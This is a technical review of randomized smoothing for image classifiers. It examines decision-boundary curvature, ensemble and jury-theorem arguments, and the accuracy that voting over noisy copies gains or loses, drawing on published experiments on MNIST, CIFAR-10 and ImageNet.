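### Do wrong regions bulge towards natural images?

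By the curvature rule, averaging moves the boundary into the wrong region only where that region bulges towards the correct one. He et al. collected some direct evidence on this by moving from an image along random directions until f's label changed, then recording the distance and the new label. On MNIST, they used 784 orthogonal directions and followed each one both ways.

From a typical minimum-distortion example, a short step in nearly every direction led back to the original class. The wrong region must therefore curve away on both sides, like the tip of a bulge. If the boundary were flat and a step one way crossed it, a step the opposite way would move further from it. OptMargin examples had more room around them, with a median distance to a boundary larger than the distance at which the vote samples, but they still had less room than natural images. He et al. trained a small network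 on these distances and the neighbouring labels, and on MNIST it distinguished OptMargin examples from natural images with about 90% accuracy. The surroundings of an attacked image can thus contain signs of the attack even where the vote in a small cube returns the wrong label.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the curvature of the decision boundary in two small networks trained on CIFAR-10, LeNet and NiN. For each of 1,000 validation images, they used the DeepFool attack to find the nearest point on the boundary and computed all the principal curvatures there. Most were close to zero, but a minority of directions had substantial curvature, more of it negative than positive. In their convention, negative curvature means that the boundary bends away from the image and the neighbouring region bulges towards it, which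 is the shape that averaging needs to correct an adversarial example just past the boundary.

The average curvature was negative for 97% of the natural images with LeNet and 94% with NiN, which means that wrong regions near natural images usually bulge towards them. For images that DeepFool had pushed over the boundary, it was positive in 96% and 93% of cases. (One table in the paper reverses these signs, but the text and the algorithm are consistent with the signs given here.) The second result mostly follows from the first, because DeepFool moves an image only just over the boundary. Both measurements therefore concern nearly the same piece of surface from opposite sides, which reverses the sign. *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, the 2018 version of the paper, describes the same asymmetry on ImageNet.

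The boundary curved in largely the same directions from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues collected 200 of these directions from one batch of training images. Random noise has about a quarter of its length in them, as expected for 200 out of 3,072 dimensions, but adversarial changes had 60% or more. Attacks therefore tend to move images along the directions in which the boundary bends most.

They also turned the asymmetry into a method for recovering labels, and it is closely related to averaging over noise. Let F be the score of some other class minus the score of the class that f currently returns. If small symmetric noise is added to the input, the first-order effects cancel, and F changes on average by about

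(σ²/2) × (the sum of the second derivatives of F)

The method estimates nearly the same sum from random directions, leaving out the direction of steepest change and rescaling by the steepness. If the average over the other classes is positive, the method treats the image as attacked and returns the class with the largest value. This is roughly the class whose score would gain most from a little noise. On three ImageNet networks, the method recovered the correct labels of 92% (GoogLeNet), 88% (CaffeNet) and 74% (VGG-19) of the attacked images.

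This supports the view that noise favours the true class near the boundary, but it doesn't show that the true class would win a vote. To win, the true class must overtake the others, whereas the method depends only on which score gains most, regardless of how far behind that score started. The method also became less reliable on GoogLeNet when Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the adversarial changes by 2 and by 5, as one would expect if the helpful shape exists only close to the boundary.

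*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) studies larger networks and looks further around each image. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues examined two ResNets on CIFAR-10, using 100 correctly classified test images. For each image they found the nearest boundary point, then the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They then measured the distance to the boundary along random directions in between. These distances grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. They conclude that adversarial examples are neither isolated points nor the result of sharp protrusions of the boundary.

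The wrong regions are broad in dozens of directions, so they are not small pockets that are narrow on all sides. They may still be narrow in many of the other 3,000 directions, and the vote depends on all of them together, so this result doesn't rule out correction. But it suggests that averaging usually shifts the edge of a large wrong region and seldom removes a whole pocket.

Paiton and colleagues' curvature results agree with the older measurement. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures, and in ordinarily trained networks the mean curvature near test images tended to be negative. The boundary between two test images was flatter than the boundary between an image and its adversarial version, so averaging over noise may help less with ordinary errors than with adversarial ones. They leave networks built from flat pieces, such as those with the common ReLU units,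 largely to future work.

Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter. If curvature allows the vote to correct errors, the vote should then correct them only over a shorter distance past the boundary. The experiments of He and colleagues fit this only loosely. OptMargin needed an extra distance of about 0.054 to reduce the vote's accuracy to 5% on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.067 on the ordinary network. But the vote classified minimum-distortion examples correctly more often on the adversarially trained network (79%) than on the ordinary one (71%). These examples lie so close to the boundary that a very slight bulge in it is enough to correct them.

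### How close to flat is the boundary?

The sign of the curvature determines which way averaging moves the boundary, but not how far. Ford and colleagues provide a way to judge the distance, though they were studying whether adversarial examples are surprisingly close to natural images, given how often networks fail on noisy ones.

Suppose that f labels an image correctly and that the errors around it fill a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary. If a share μ of the noisy copies falls on the wrong side, the nearest error is at distance

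d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.23.

Ford and colleagues tested this on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some with ordinary training, some with noise augmentation and one with adversarial training. For each test image, they found the noise level at which f mislabels 1% of its noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent, a standard attack, to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts. They concluded that explaining adversarial examples doesn't require assuming anything strange about the boundary.

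The predicted distance is also the certified radius of g for a vote share of p_A = 1 − μ. If f's nearest error is closer than the line predicts, it lies inside this radius, and g is guaranteed to correct it. Otherwise, f makes no errors inside the radius for g to correct. Most images are close to the line, so the vote at these noise levels can provably correct only errors in a thin layer.

Of the two adversarial errors cited earlier from this paper, one is closer to the original image than a flat boundary would predict, and the other is farther away. For the ImageNet image, 0.1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.08 went to one wrong class. A flat boundary would put the nearest such error at 0.246, but the attack found one at 0.189. That wrong region is therefore narrower than a half-space, and g would correct this error if there were no other errors in the noise. For the CIFAR-10 image, 0.21%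 of the copies at σ = 0.04 went to the wrong class. A flat boundary would put the nearest error at 0.114 (the paper prints 0.081), but the attack found one at 0.159. The attack may have missed the nearest error, though, so the true distance could be shorter.

A half-space could still be a poor description at the distances where the noisy copies lie, which matter most to the vote. To test this, Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each image and searched for the nearest error to each copy. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives an upper limit on the median distance from a copy to its nearest error for any given error rate, and a half-space reaches that limit exactly. Five networks all came close to the limit, so their error regions also resemble half-spaces when viewed from the noisy copies.

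Two adversarially trained networks were exceptions. The CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the line, and its nearest errors were further away than they would be if the boundary were flat. The MNIST network resisted small changes well but labelled only 78% of the digits correctly in noise at σ = 0.3, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues took all their measurements around correctly classified images and, in the first test, used noise levels at which f rarely fails. A vote at a higher noise level, or one centred on an adversarial example, might involve boundaries of a different shape.

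A wrong region can bulge even if its boundary is nearly flat, because slight bends in many directions add up. A shift of 0.07 is enough to undo an attack that stops as soon as the label becomes wrong.

### Noise moves the scores without always changing the label

An attack that continues past the boundary can leave images further from the nearest boundary than they were originally. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) used projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10. The attack changed each colour value by up to 8/255 and kept increasing the network's error within that limit. On the straight line from the natural image to the adversarial one, the label changed after 43% of the way on average, so more than half of the change lay beyond the boundary. The distance to the nearest boundary in any direction averaged 0.37 for the adversarial examples and 0.27 for the natural images.

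Roth and colleagues then added random noise to the adversarial examples and tracked the probability the network assigned to each class. With small and moderate noise, the probability of the true class rose faster than that of any other competing class, but it never became the highest. They write that this is why adding noise to an adversarial example "does not recover the natural class in general". Noise shifts the scores toward the true class, as the curvature measurements suggest, but not enough to change the prediction for examples this deep.

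They also averaged the network's predictions over planes that contained the adversarial direction and one random direction. In these plots, the adversarial example sat inside a cone, with the true class on both sides. The cone resembles the bulge that He and colleagues found, but the example lies too deep inside it for the vote to recover the true class.

For an image that f labels y, Roth and colleagues measured how much noise raises the score of each other class z relative to y, rather than counting votes. They compared each rise with the usual change for ordinary images. An unusually large rise suggests that the image is an altered member of class z. A second, simple classifier then picks the label from all the rises. On their strongest CIFAR-10 network, the attack had reduced accuracy to 2.6%. The method restored it to 92.7%, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%.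 So noise can reveal the true class of an example that a vote would still get wrong. However, they trained the second classifier on adversarial examples, which voting doesn't require.

These repairs also got weaker once the attacker took the noise into account. Roth and colleagues computed each step of the attack from an average over 100 noisy copies, so that the change would still work under noise. Accuracy with the defence then dropped to 56%. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that other researchers later exposed flaws in the test using an attack objective written for it.

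## Is a vote over noisy copies an ensemble in the statistical sense?

Cao and Gong called the effect of their vote "ensembling". In statistics, ensembles improve predictions for known reasons and under known conditions. Whether a vote over noisy copies meets those conditions depends on whether one treats the noise or the training of the base classifier f as random.

### Why a majority can beat its members

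The classic argument for majorities is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a jury has to choose between two answers, and each juror independently picks the right one with probability p. As the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 1 if p is above one half and falls toward 0 if p is below one half.

Two jurors added to a jury with an odd number of members can change the verdict only if it rests on a single vote and they both vote the other way. With a one-vote margin, all the old votes but one cancel out, and the remaining juror is right with probability p. The new jurors therefore overturn a wrong verdict with probability (1 − p)p² and a right one with probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger, and the new jurors make the jury more accurate, exactly when p is above one half.

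If three jurors are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If two of them copied the third, the vote would be right only 80% of the time.

### Bagging

Machine learning rarely has independent predictors, because there is usually only one training set. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced a way to approximate them. The method draws examples at random from the training set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, and trains a predictor on them. It repeats this (50 times in the paper's classification experiments) and lets the predictors vote. On eleven data sets, this reduced the error rate of decision trees by between 6% and 77%. On a simulated problem where no method can have an error rate below 14%, the rate fell from 29.1% to 19.3%.

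Breiman found that bagging works when the training procedure is unstable, meaning that a small change in the training set can change the predictor a lot. Decision trees and neural networks are unstable. Nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the labels of the most similar training examples, are stable, and bagging can make stable methods slightly worse.

He also identified when a vote helps. Suppose that 90% of inputs like x belong to class 1, and that 60% of training sets yield a predictor that returns class 1 for x. A single predictor is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A vote over many training sets always returns class 1 and is right with probability 0.90, which is the best any method can do. A vote can improve on poor predictors as long as they return the right class more often than any other, but it lowers accuracy if they return a wrong class most often.

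In *Analyzing Bagging*, Bühlmann and Yu (2002) calculated how bagging affects an unstable predictor. Their simplest example returns 1 if the average of the training data is at most some threshold, and 0 otherwise. If the threshold equals the true average, the predictor returns 0 or 1 with equal probability depending on the data it receives, so its variance is 1/4. Bagging replaces this hard step with a smooth curve, the same Φ that gives the vote share near a flat boundary. With enough data, the bagged output is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which reduces the variance to 1/12, a third of its original value. Bagging does not change a linear predictor, and it barely improves a continuous predictor with a kink.

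The threefold reduction applies to the bagged output as a number. Softening an unstable decision improves that estimate, but it doesn't necessarily improve the label. In the large-sample limit, thresholding the number at one half gives the original hard decision again, just as a vote over noise leaves a flat boundary where it was.

### Scores always gain from averaging, but labels may not

Breiman showed that the squared error of an average of numerical predictions is never larger than the average squared error of the individual predictions. The same holds for any convex measure of error, including the logarithmic loss used to train most classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right label. Training with noise therefore minimises an upper bound on the logarithmic loss of the averaged network, which is how Liu and colleagues justified their 2017 method,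 Random Self-Ensemble.

Classification error is not a convex function of the predicted probabilities, so averaging can increase it. Suppose there are two labels, and the network gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on 40% of the noisy copies and 0.1 on the other 60%. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.42, which lowers the logarithmic loss from a mean of 1.42 over the copies to 0.87. But because 0.42 is below one half, the averaged prediction is always the wrong label, while the prediction from a single random copy is right 40% of the time.

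*Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) shows that adding members never increases an ensemble's expected loss when the loss is convex. It also shows that, for classification error, once an ensemble has enough members, adding more lowers its expected error on inputs where its limiting prediction is right and raises it on inputs where that prediction is wrong.

Over a whole test set, the effect of voting depends on how many inputs are of each kind. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, explain that the error rate of a majority vote can reach but not exceed twice the average error rate of its members. The vote is wrong on an input only if at least half of the members are wrong there, so each input the vote gets wrong adds at least half an error to the members' average number of errors.

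They also show that the vote is never worse than its average member under a condition they call competence. For any given distance from one half, among the inputs on which the share of wrong members is within that distance, the wrong members must be in the minority on at least half. The condition held in all their experiments, which covered random forests, bagging and several kinds of neural-network ensemble, but not noisy copies of an image.

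### Noisy copies as jurors

For a fixed draw of noise ε, the rule "label x as f(x + ε)" is a classifier whose class regions are those of f, all shifted by the same amount. Different draws give different shifted classifiers, and the smoothed classifier g is their majority vote, as Theisen and colleagues define the term. In this formal sense g is an ensemble, so its error is at most twice the average error of the shifted classifiers.

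For a single input, the votes meet Condorcet's requirement of independence. With f and x fixed, only the noise varies between copies, and the program draws it independently for each one. With two labels, the majority of 101 copies is right about 98% of the time if each copy votes for the right label with probability 0.6, and about 2% of the time if that probability is 0.4.

Suppose the right label has a share of 0.6 on eight of ten inputs and 0.4 on the other two. A single noisy copy is then right 56% of the time on average. The full vote is right on the first eight inputs and wrong on the other two, so its accuracy is 80%. A vote of 101 copies already reaches 79%.

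The shares can also make the vote less accurate than a single noisy copy. Suppose the right label has a share of 0.45 on six inputs and 1 on the other four. One noisy copy is then right 67% of the time, but the full vote is right only 40% of the time. These inputs fail the competence condition because the right label narrowly loses on six of them and narrowly wins on none. Too much noise could produce this pattern by pushing the right label's share just below one half on many images.

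Both examples compare the vote with a single noisy copy. Someone deciding whether to use smoothing needs to compare the vote with f on the original image. Ensemble theory doesn't cover that comparison, because f without noise is not a typical member of the ensemble. If f labels nine of the first ten inputs correctly without noise, the vote is 24 percentage points more accurate than its members but 10 points less accurate than f without noise. The network that Liu and colleagues trained without noise is an extreme case, with an accuracy of about 20% under averaging.

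For an input just on the wrong side of a flat boundary, adding more votes makes the result converge to the wrong label that f gave in the first place. At σ = 0.25 and a distance of 0.01 from the boundary, one noisy copy gets the right label about 48.4% of the time, by luck. A vote of 101 copies is right 37% of the time, and a vote of 10,001 copies is right less than 0.1% of the time.

Condorcet's theorem assumes a fixed vote share. For noisy copies, that share depends on the shape of f's class regions, so any correction comes from that shape. The ensemble argument explains only why a program can reliably find the majority class by sampling noisy copies.

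A few noisy copies are often enough. If the classifier gives the right label on 80% of noisy copies, a majority vote is correct 94% of the time with five copies and 99% of the time with eleven. Liu and colleagues reported that the accuracy of Random Self-Ensemble stopped rising at about ten noisy passes. Voting adds least to accuracy on images with large certified radii, because the classifier is already right on, for example, 99% of their noisy copies.

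### Every vote comes from the same network

Bagging trains its predictors on different training sets, so their vote cancels some of the errors caused by the accidents of a particular set. In smoothing, all the votes come from one trained network. If an accident of training gave that network a region of wrong predictions that most networks would not have, that region is the same for every noisy copy.

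A short calculation separates the two kinds of variation. Fix an image, and let p be the vote share that a trained network gives its right label. If we trained the network again with a different random seed, p would change. Over both training and noise, the variance of the fraction of right votes among n copies is

E[p(1 − p)]/n + Var(p)

where the expectation and the variance are taken over training runs. More copies shrink the first term towards zero. They have no effect on the second.

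The earlier numbers can also describe one image and ten networks, where eight networks give the right label a share of 0.6 and two give it a share of 0.4. Someone who picks one network at random and takes a full vote over noise is wrong with probability 0.2, however many copies they use. If they could instead pick a network at random for each copy, each vote would be right with probability 0.56, and a majority of 1,001 copies would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The correlation between two votes from the same network is only about 0.03, but it is the same for every pair, so adding copies doesn't average it out, and the majority doesn't reliably converge on the right label as it would under the jury theorem.

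The noisy copies are independent samples of g, but they are not independent evidence about the true label. Averaging over training runs can also fail. If eight of the ten networks had given the right label a share of 0.4, a vote drawn from all ten would have given the wrong label.

### Does the protection come from averaging or from unpredictability?

Noise could also protect a classifier independently of voting, because an attacker who doesn't know which noise the classifier will draw may find it harder to design an effective change to the image. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested this on CIFAR-10 by comparing ordinary smoothing, which draws fresh noise for each prediction, with a version that reuses the same noise every time. With about five or more noisy copies, the two versions had the same accuracy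 under projected gradient descent attacks, even though the attacker knew the fixed noise. Lucas and colleagues concluded that the robustness comes from the "self-ensembling" effect of combining several predictions near the original image, not from randomness.

The experiment is good evidence that the protection does not come from unpredictability. An attacker who knows the noise faces a fixed, fully known classifier, but this attack did no better with that knowledge. A likely reason is that the attacker must still find one change that flips most of the copies at once. With more than a few copies, a change that does this for one set of draws will probably do it for another.

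The evidence for self-ensembling is weaker. Both versions took a vote and used a network trained on noisy images, so comparing them can't show how much of the robustness came from the vote and how much from the training. That would also require attacking the same network without noise at test time. Liu and colleagues made this kind of comparison for Random Self-Ensemble, and the network with noise only in training did worse under small attacks than the full method. But their test-time noise also disturbed the gradients that the attack depended on, so averaging may not explain all of the improvement. Neither experiment shows that the copies make independent errors, as members of a statistical ensemble should. The same results would be expected if the vote worked geometrically, by moving the boundary a little way into bulging wrong regions.

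Fixing the noise invalidates the certificate, which requires the sampled copies to be a fair sample of the noise around the input. An attacker who knows the draws could search for an image on which they are unrepresentative. But fixed noise also prevents an attacker from succeeding by submitting the same image repeatedly, because the answer is the same every time. Suppose instead that each vote uses 101 fresh copies and is right 98% of the time. Someone who submits the same image 100 times will then get at least one wrong label with a probability of almost 0.9, unless the program abstains on close votes. In the experiments of Lucas and colleagues, smoothing with fresh noise was less robust to repeated attempts than the fixed version, even with the 100 copies per prediction that Cohen and colleagues had used.

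Randomness matters more in defences that don't average. One such defence adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model (a generative network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones) and classifies the result once. When Lucas and colleagues fixed the initial noise in a defence of this type, its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67%. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, found a much larger effect when they also revealed the random numbers the diffusion model uses to remove noise. Accuracy under attack was 47% when the attacker knew only the model and 17% when the attacker also knew the noise. They argue that noise alone may not smooth out a network's response to small changes, while an average over many draws may. This agrees with the result for smoothing, where hiding the draws made no difference once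 several copies were averaged.

### Adding separately trained networks

Training several networks can reduce the variation that noise sampling leaves untouched. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues analysed what this adds to smoothing. Their base classifier f averages the scores of k networks of the same design, trained with different random seeds, and the certificate applies to it unchanged.

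Their analysis concerns the margin, the winning label's score minus that of a competitor. For a given image, they split the variance of the margin into a part that comes from training and a part that comes from noise. The training part describes how much the networks' scores on the clean image vary from seed to seed. The noise part describes how much the scores move when noise is added to the image. Averaging k networks multiplies each part by

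(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k

where ζ is the correlation between two networks for that part, with one value for training and another for noise. If the networks were unrelated (ζ = 0), the variance would fall to 1/k of its former value. If they were identical (ζ = 1), it wouldn't fall at all. In between, it approaches a floor of ζ times its former value. With ζ = 0.5, three networks reduce the variance to 67%, ten to 55%, and fifty to 51%.

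Adding networks reduces the noise part even though all of them receive the same noisy copy, because they react differently to the same noise and some of their reactions cancel. Drawing more copies for a single network can't reduce it, because that only gives a more exact estimate of the network's vote share and doesn't change the share itself.

Suppose there are two labels and the margin is normally distributed over the noise. A vote share of 0.6 then means that the average margin is 0.25 standard deviations above zero. Averaging ten networks with ζ = 0.5 and the same average margin reduces the standard deviation to 74% of its former value, which raises the share to 0.63. At σ = 0.25, the certified radius grows by 35%, from 0.063 to 0.085. If the average margin is instead 0.25 standard deviations below zero, the right label's share falls from 0.40 to 0.37, and the wrong label is certified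 at the larger radius. Horváth and colleagues assume that the average prediction is correct when they derive their gains.

In their example for one CIFAR-10 image, using fifty networks instead of one raised the expected certified radius by 191%, while drawing fifty times as many noisy copies for a single network raised it by 28%. The advantage of adding networks was greatest for images near a decision boundary, where a small increase in the vote share matters more than a tighter estimate of it.

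They report that ensembles of 3 to 10 networks increased the average certified radius across test images by 5% to 21% over the strongest single member. An image counts as zero in this average if the classifier mislabels it or abstains. The table shows their main results, for ten networks on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and three on ImageNet at σ = 1. "Consistency" training penalises a network for labelling noisy copies of an image differently, and "SmoothAdv" trains it on adversarial examples aimed at the smoothed classifier.

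| Data and training | Average radius, one network | Average radius, ensemble | Gain | Accuracy at radius 0, one network → ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise augmentation | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% | 65.8% → 69.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 7% | 63.2% → 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% | 52.6% → 52.4% |
| ImageNet, noise augmentation | 0.875 | 0.968 | 11% | 43.6% → 43.8% |
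| ImageNet, Consistency | 1.022 | 1.108 | 8% | 43.2% → 44.6% |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 1.011 | 1.065 | 5% | 40.6% → 38.6% |

One of the six gains falls below the reported range. The last column shows how many images each classifier labels correctly, however small the radius. The average radius grew in all six cases, but accuracy rose clearly in only one and fell slightly in two. With only 500 test images per data set, a difference of one or two points may be chance. The extra networks mostly strengthened majorities that were already right and corrected few labels.

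Most of the benefit came from the first three to five networks, as one would expect if the variance has a floor. In *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023) derive a similar floor for ensembles that mix networks from different training methods. The floor depends on the covariance between the networks' margins, and they warn that an ensemble may do harm if this covariance is as large as the variance of a single network's margin. Theisen and colleagues found that ensembles help less when their members are large enough to fit the training data perfectly, as modern image networks usually are. Such networks disagree too little, relative to their error rate, for a vote to correct many errors.

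Researchers continue to combine the two kinds of averaging. *CEAR* (2026) applies smoothing to each network in an ensemble and extends the certificate to the whole ensemble, and *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) studies the theory of majority votes under smoothing. Networks trained on the same photographs still share many mistakes, and adding more networks or more noise will not correct an error when most of the networks favour the same wrong label.

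## Does averaging raise accuracy on ordinary test images?

Whether averaging raises accuracy depends on the baseline. Comparing the vote over many noisy copies of an image with the same network's prediction on a single noisy copy measures the effect of voting alone. Comparing the vote with that network's prediction on the unaltered image measures the combined effect of noise and voting on an already trained classifier. Someone choosing between a smoothed classifier and an ordinary one needs to compare the vote with the predictions of a network trained and tested without noise.

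### One noisy copy

Accuracy on one noisy copy of each test image equals the right label's vote share, averaged over the images. Each certified radius corresponds to a vote share, so we can work out limits on this accuracy from the certified accuracies that Cohen and colleagues report. Their smoothed classifier labelled 77% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly at σ = 0.25. It was correct with a radius of at least 0.25 on 61% of the images, which requires a vote share of 84%. The radius was at least 0.5 on 42% of the images (a share of 97.7%) and at least 0.75 on 25% (99.9%).

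On that 77% of the images, a single noisy copy sometimes gets the wrong label, and the vote corrects these errors. This raises accuracy by between 3 and 11 percentage points, depending on where the shares lie within each range. On the other 23%, the right label has no clear majority, but a single noisy copy still sometimes gets it. The vote loses most of these correct answers, which lowers accuracy by up to 11.5 points. A single noisy copy is therefore right between 66% and 86% of the time, and the vote could be more or less accurate than that.

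We can narrow the range by guessing that vote shares become less common below one half in the same way as they do above it. One noisy copy would then be right about 76% of the time, and the vote would gain about one percentage point.

Drawing more noisy copies of each image raises accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, PREDICT was right on 65% of images with 100 copies, wrong on 23%, and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies it was right on 69%, wrong on 30%, and abstained on 1%. Of the 11-point drop in abstentions, on balance 4 points went to right answers and 7 to wrong ones, so the leading label is wrong more often than right on the closest votes.

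### A network trained without noise

Voting over noisy copies of an image is less accurate than using an ordinary network, and the gap widens as the noise grows. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, built on ResNet-50, were right on 67% of images at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. They plot the undefended network's accuracy but don't give the number. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) reports accuracies of 70% to 80% for four standard ImageNet networks trained without noise, including ResNet-50. The loss is therefore somewhere between 3 and 13 points at the lowest noise level and between 26 and 36 at the highest.

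These ImageNet figures come from 500 images, so each could be off by a few points. An image also counts as a failure when CERTIFY abstains, which it does whenever the leading label has less than half of the vote. PREDICT only needs a clear lead over the runner-up, which probably explains why its accuracy at σ = 0.25 is 69%, compared with 67% for CERTIFY.

On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifiers, which used a 110-layer residual network as the base classifier, were right on 83% of images at σ = 0.12, 77% at 0.25, 66% at 0.5 and 47% at 1.0. (A residual network is built from blocks that each add a correction to their input.) Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies*, trained a residual network of the same depth without noise, and it was right on 94.3%. Compared with that network, the smoothed classifiers' accuracy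 was about 11 points lower at the smallest noise level and about half as high at the largest.

The same σ lowers accuracy less on ImageNet because the images are larger. Neighbouring pixels in a large image show nearly the same thing, so a network can average them to cancel some of the noise. Cohen and colleagues prove this by taking a smoothed classifier for small images and building one for images twice as wide and twice as high, which first averages each two-by-two block of pixels. The averaging halves the noise, so the new classifier makes the same predictions at twice the noise level.

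When networks come from different papers, differences in training can affect the comparison. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) used a single architecture, ViT-B/16, a large transformer network already trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. After fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 images, the network was right on 98.1% of the test set. When it was fine-tuned on noisy images, the vote was right on 87.0% at σ = 0.25, 69.9% at 0.5 and 42.2% at 1.0. Smoothing therefore lowered this network's accuracy by 11 points at σ = 0.25, compared with about 17 for the older residual network. At σ = 0.5, both lost about 28 points. At σ = 1.0, the newer network lost 56 points and the older one 47, which left the newer network less accurate.

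Abstentions on close votes account for a large part of the loss. Jeong and Shin also measured accuracy under a more forgiving rule, which uses the clean network's label whenever the vote, now with only 100 copies, abstains. This raised the three figures to 92.7%, 87.4% and 75.6%. The remaining gap to the clean network's 98.1% implies that on at least 5.4%, 10.7% and 22.5% of the images, respectively, the clean network was right but the vote returned a wrong label without abstaining.

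### The same network with and without the vote

All of those losses reflect two changes, because the smoothed classifiers were trained with noise and also took a vote over noisy copies of each image at test time. Testing a network trained only on clean images isolates the effect of the vote. When the noisy copies came from a small cube around each image, Cao and Gong found at best a slight gain on MNIST, and He and colleagues found a loss of 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10. With the larger noise used by Liu and colleagues, accuracy fell to about 20%.

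Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, separated the effects of training with noise and voting over noisy copies more systematically. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, which contains 43 classes of German traffic signs. For each dataset, they took networks trained with and without noise and tested both by voting over 10,000 noisy copies of each image at a range of noise levels. They also tested the noise-trained networks without voting.

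Under the vote, accuracy collapsed at lower noise levels for networks trained without noise than for those trained with it. By the time the noise was large enough for the vote to protect the networks trained without noise against attacks, their accuracy on ordinary images was already falling. Networks trained with noise also lost accuracy on ordinary images steadily as σ rose. The gap between training and test accuracy narrowed at the same time, and in one case test accuracy was higher. A network trained with a lot of noise can't memorise its training images as easily, so its accuracy is about the same on both sets.

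The noise-trained networks resisted attacks about as well without a vote as with one, especially at low noise levels. If training alone gives similar protection, the vote adds the certificate but perhaps not much practical robustness. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because Gao and colleagues attacked the networks without a vote using ordinary projected gradient descent and the smoothed ones using a version designed for smoothing. Both attacks ran for 20 steps, and a longer attack might have shown a difference.

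Noise-trained networks also complicate the comparison on ordinary images. A network trained at σ = 0.5 is trained only on images with that much noise, which lie far from the originals, so a clean photograph is unlike its training data. If the vote is more accurate than such a network on clean images, this may be because the added noise makes the images resemble the training data, not because averaging has corrected a badly placed boundary.

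Here are the percentages of test images labelled correctly in all three comparisons. The ranges for one noisy copy are calculated as above.

| Baseline | Experiment | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy copy, same network | Cohen and colleagues, CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 66–86 | 77 |
| One noisy copy, same network | Cohen and colleagues, CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 54–77 | 66 |
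| Clean image, same network | Cao and Gong, MNIST, uniform noise up to 0.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Clean image, same network | Cao and Gong, CIFAR-10, uniform noise up to 0.02 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| Clean image, same network | He and colleagues, CIFAR-10, uniform noise up to 0.02 | 96 | 93 |
| Network trained without noise | Cohen and colleagues, CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 / 0.25 / 0.5 / 1.0 | 94.3 (from Wang and colleagues) | 83 / 77 / 66 / 47 |
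| Network trained without noise | Jeong and Shin, CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 / 0.5 / 1.0 | 98.1 | 87.0 / 69.9 / 42.2 |
| Network trained without noise | Cohen and colleagues, ImageNet, σ = 0.25 / 0.5 / 1.0 | 70–80 (from Shanmugam and colleagues) | 67 / 57 / 44 |

The networks in the clean-image rows were trained without noise, so those rows also compare averaging with an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 the loss is small or absent, probably because the noise has a standard deviation only about a tenth of the smallest σ that Cohen and colleagues used. The MNIST noise is much stronger, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, but Cao and Gong chose the largest cube that didn't lower validation accuracy.

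### When neighbours share no label

Averaging over a neighbourhood can only help if the neighbourhood tends to have the right label. To test what happens when it doesn't, Gao and colleagues gave every MNIST image a random label from 0 to 9, so two nearly identical sevens might be labelled 3 and 8. They then trained a network on these labels at various noise levels σ, ran the vote at the same σ, and repeated the procedure 30 times with new random labels.

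With no noise, the network memorised every labelling and reached 100% on the training images. As the noise rose, training accuracy fell. At each noise level, the vote was less accurate on the training images than the same network without the vote. (Accuracy on the test images stayed at about 10%, as it must when there is nothing to learn.)

To fit a random label, the network has to assign that label to a small region around the image, and averaging removes correct regions as readily as wrong ones. Averaging works much better on real photographs because neighbouring images usually share a label. But a real test set also has some images whose neighbours mostly belong to another class, and averaging overturns correct predictions on these just as it overturns errors elsewhere.

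Gao and colleagues prove a related theorem about training with noise. In their simplified model, each training image votes on the label of every point, with a weight equal to the density of the noise at that distance. Suppose one image x* has a label that none of the others share. With Gaussian noise, x* keeps its label only if

Σ exp(−‖x* − x′‖²/2σ²) < 1

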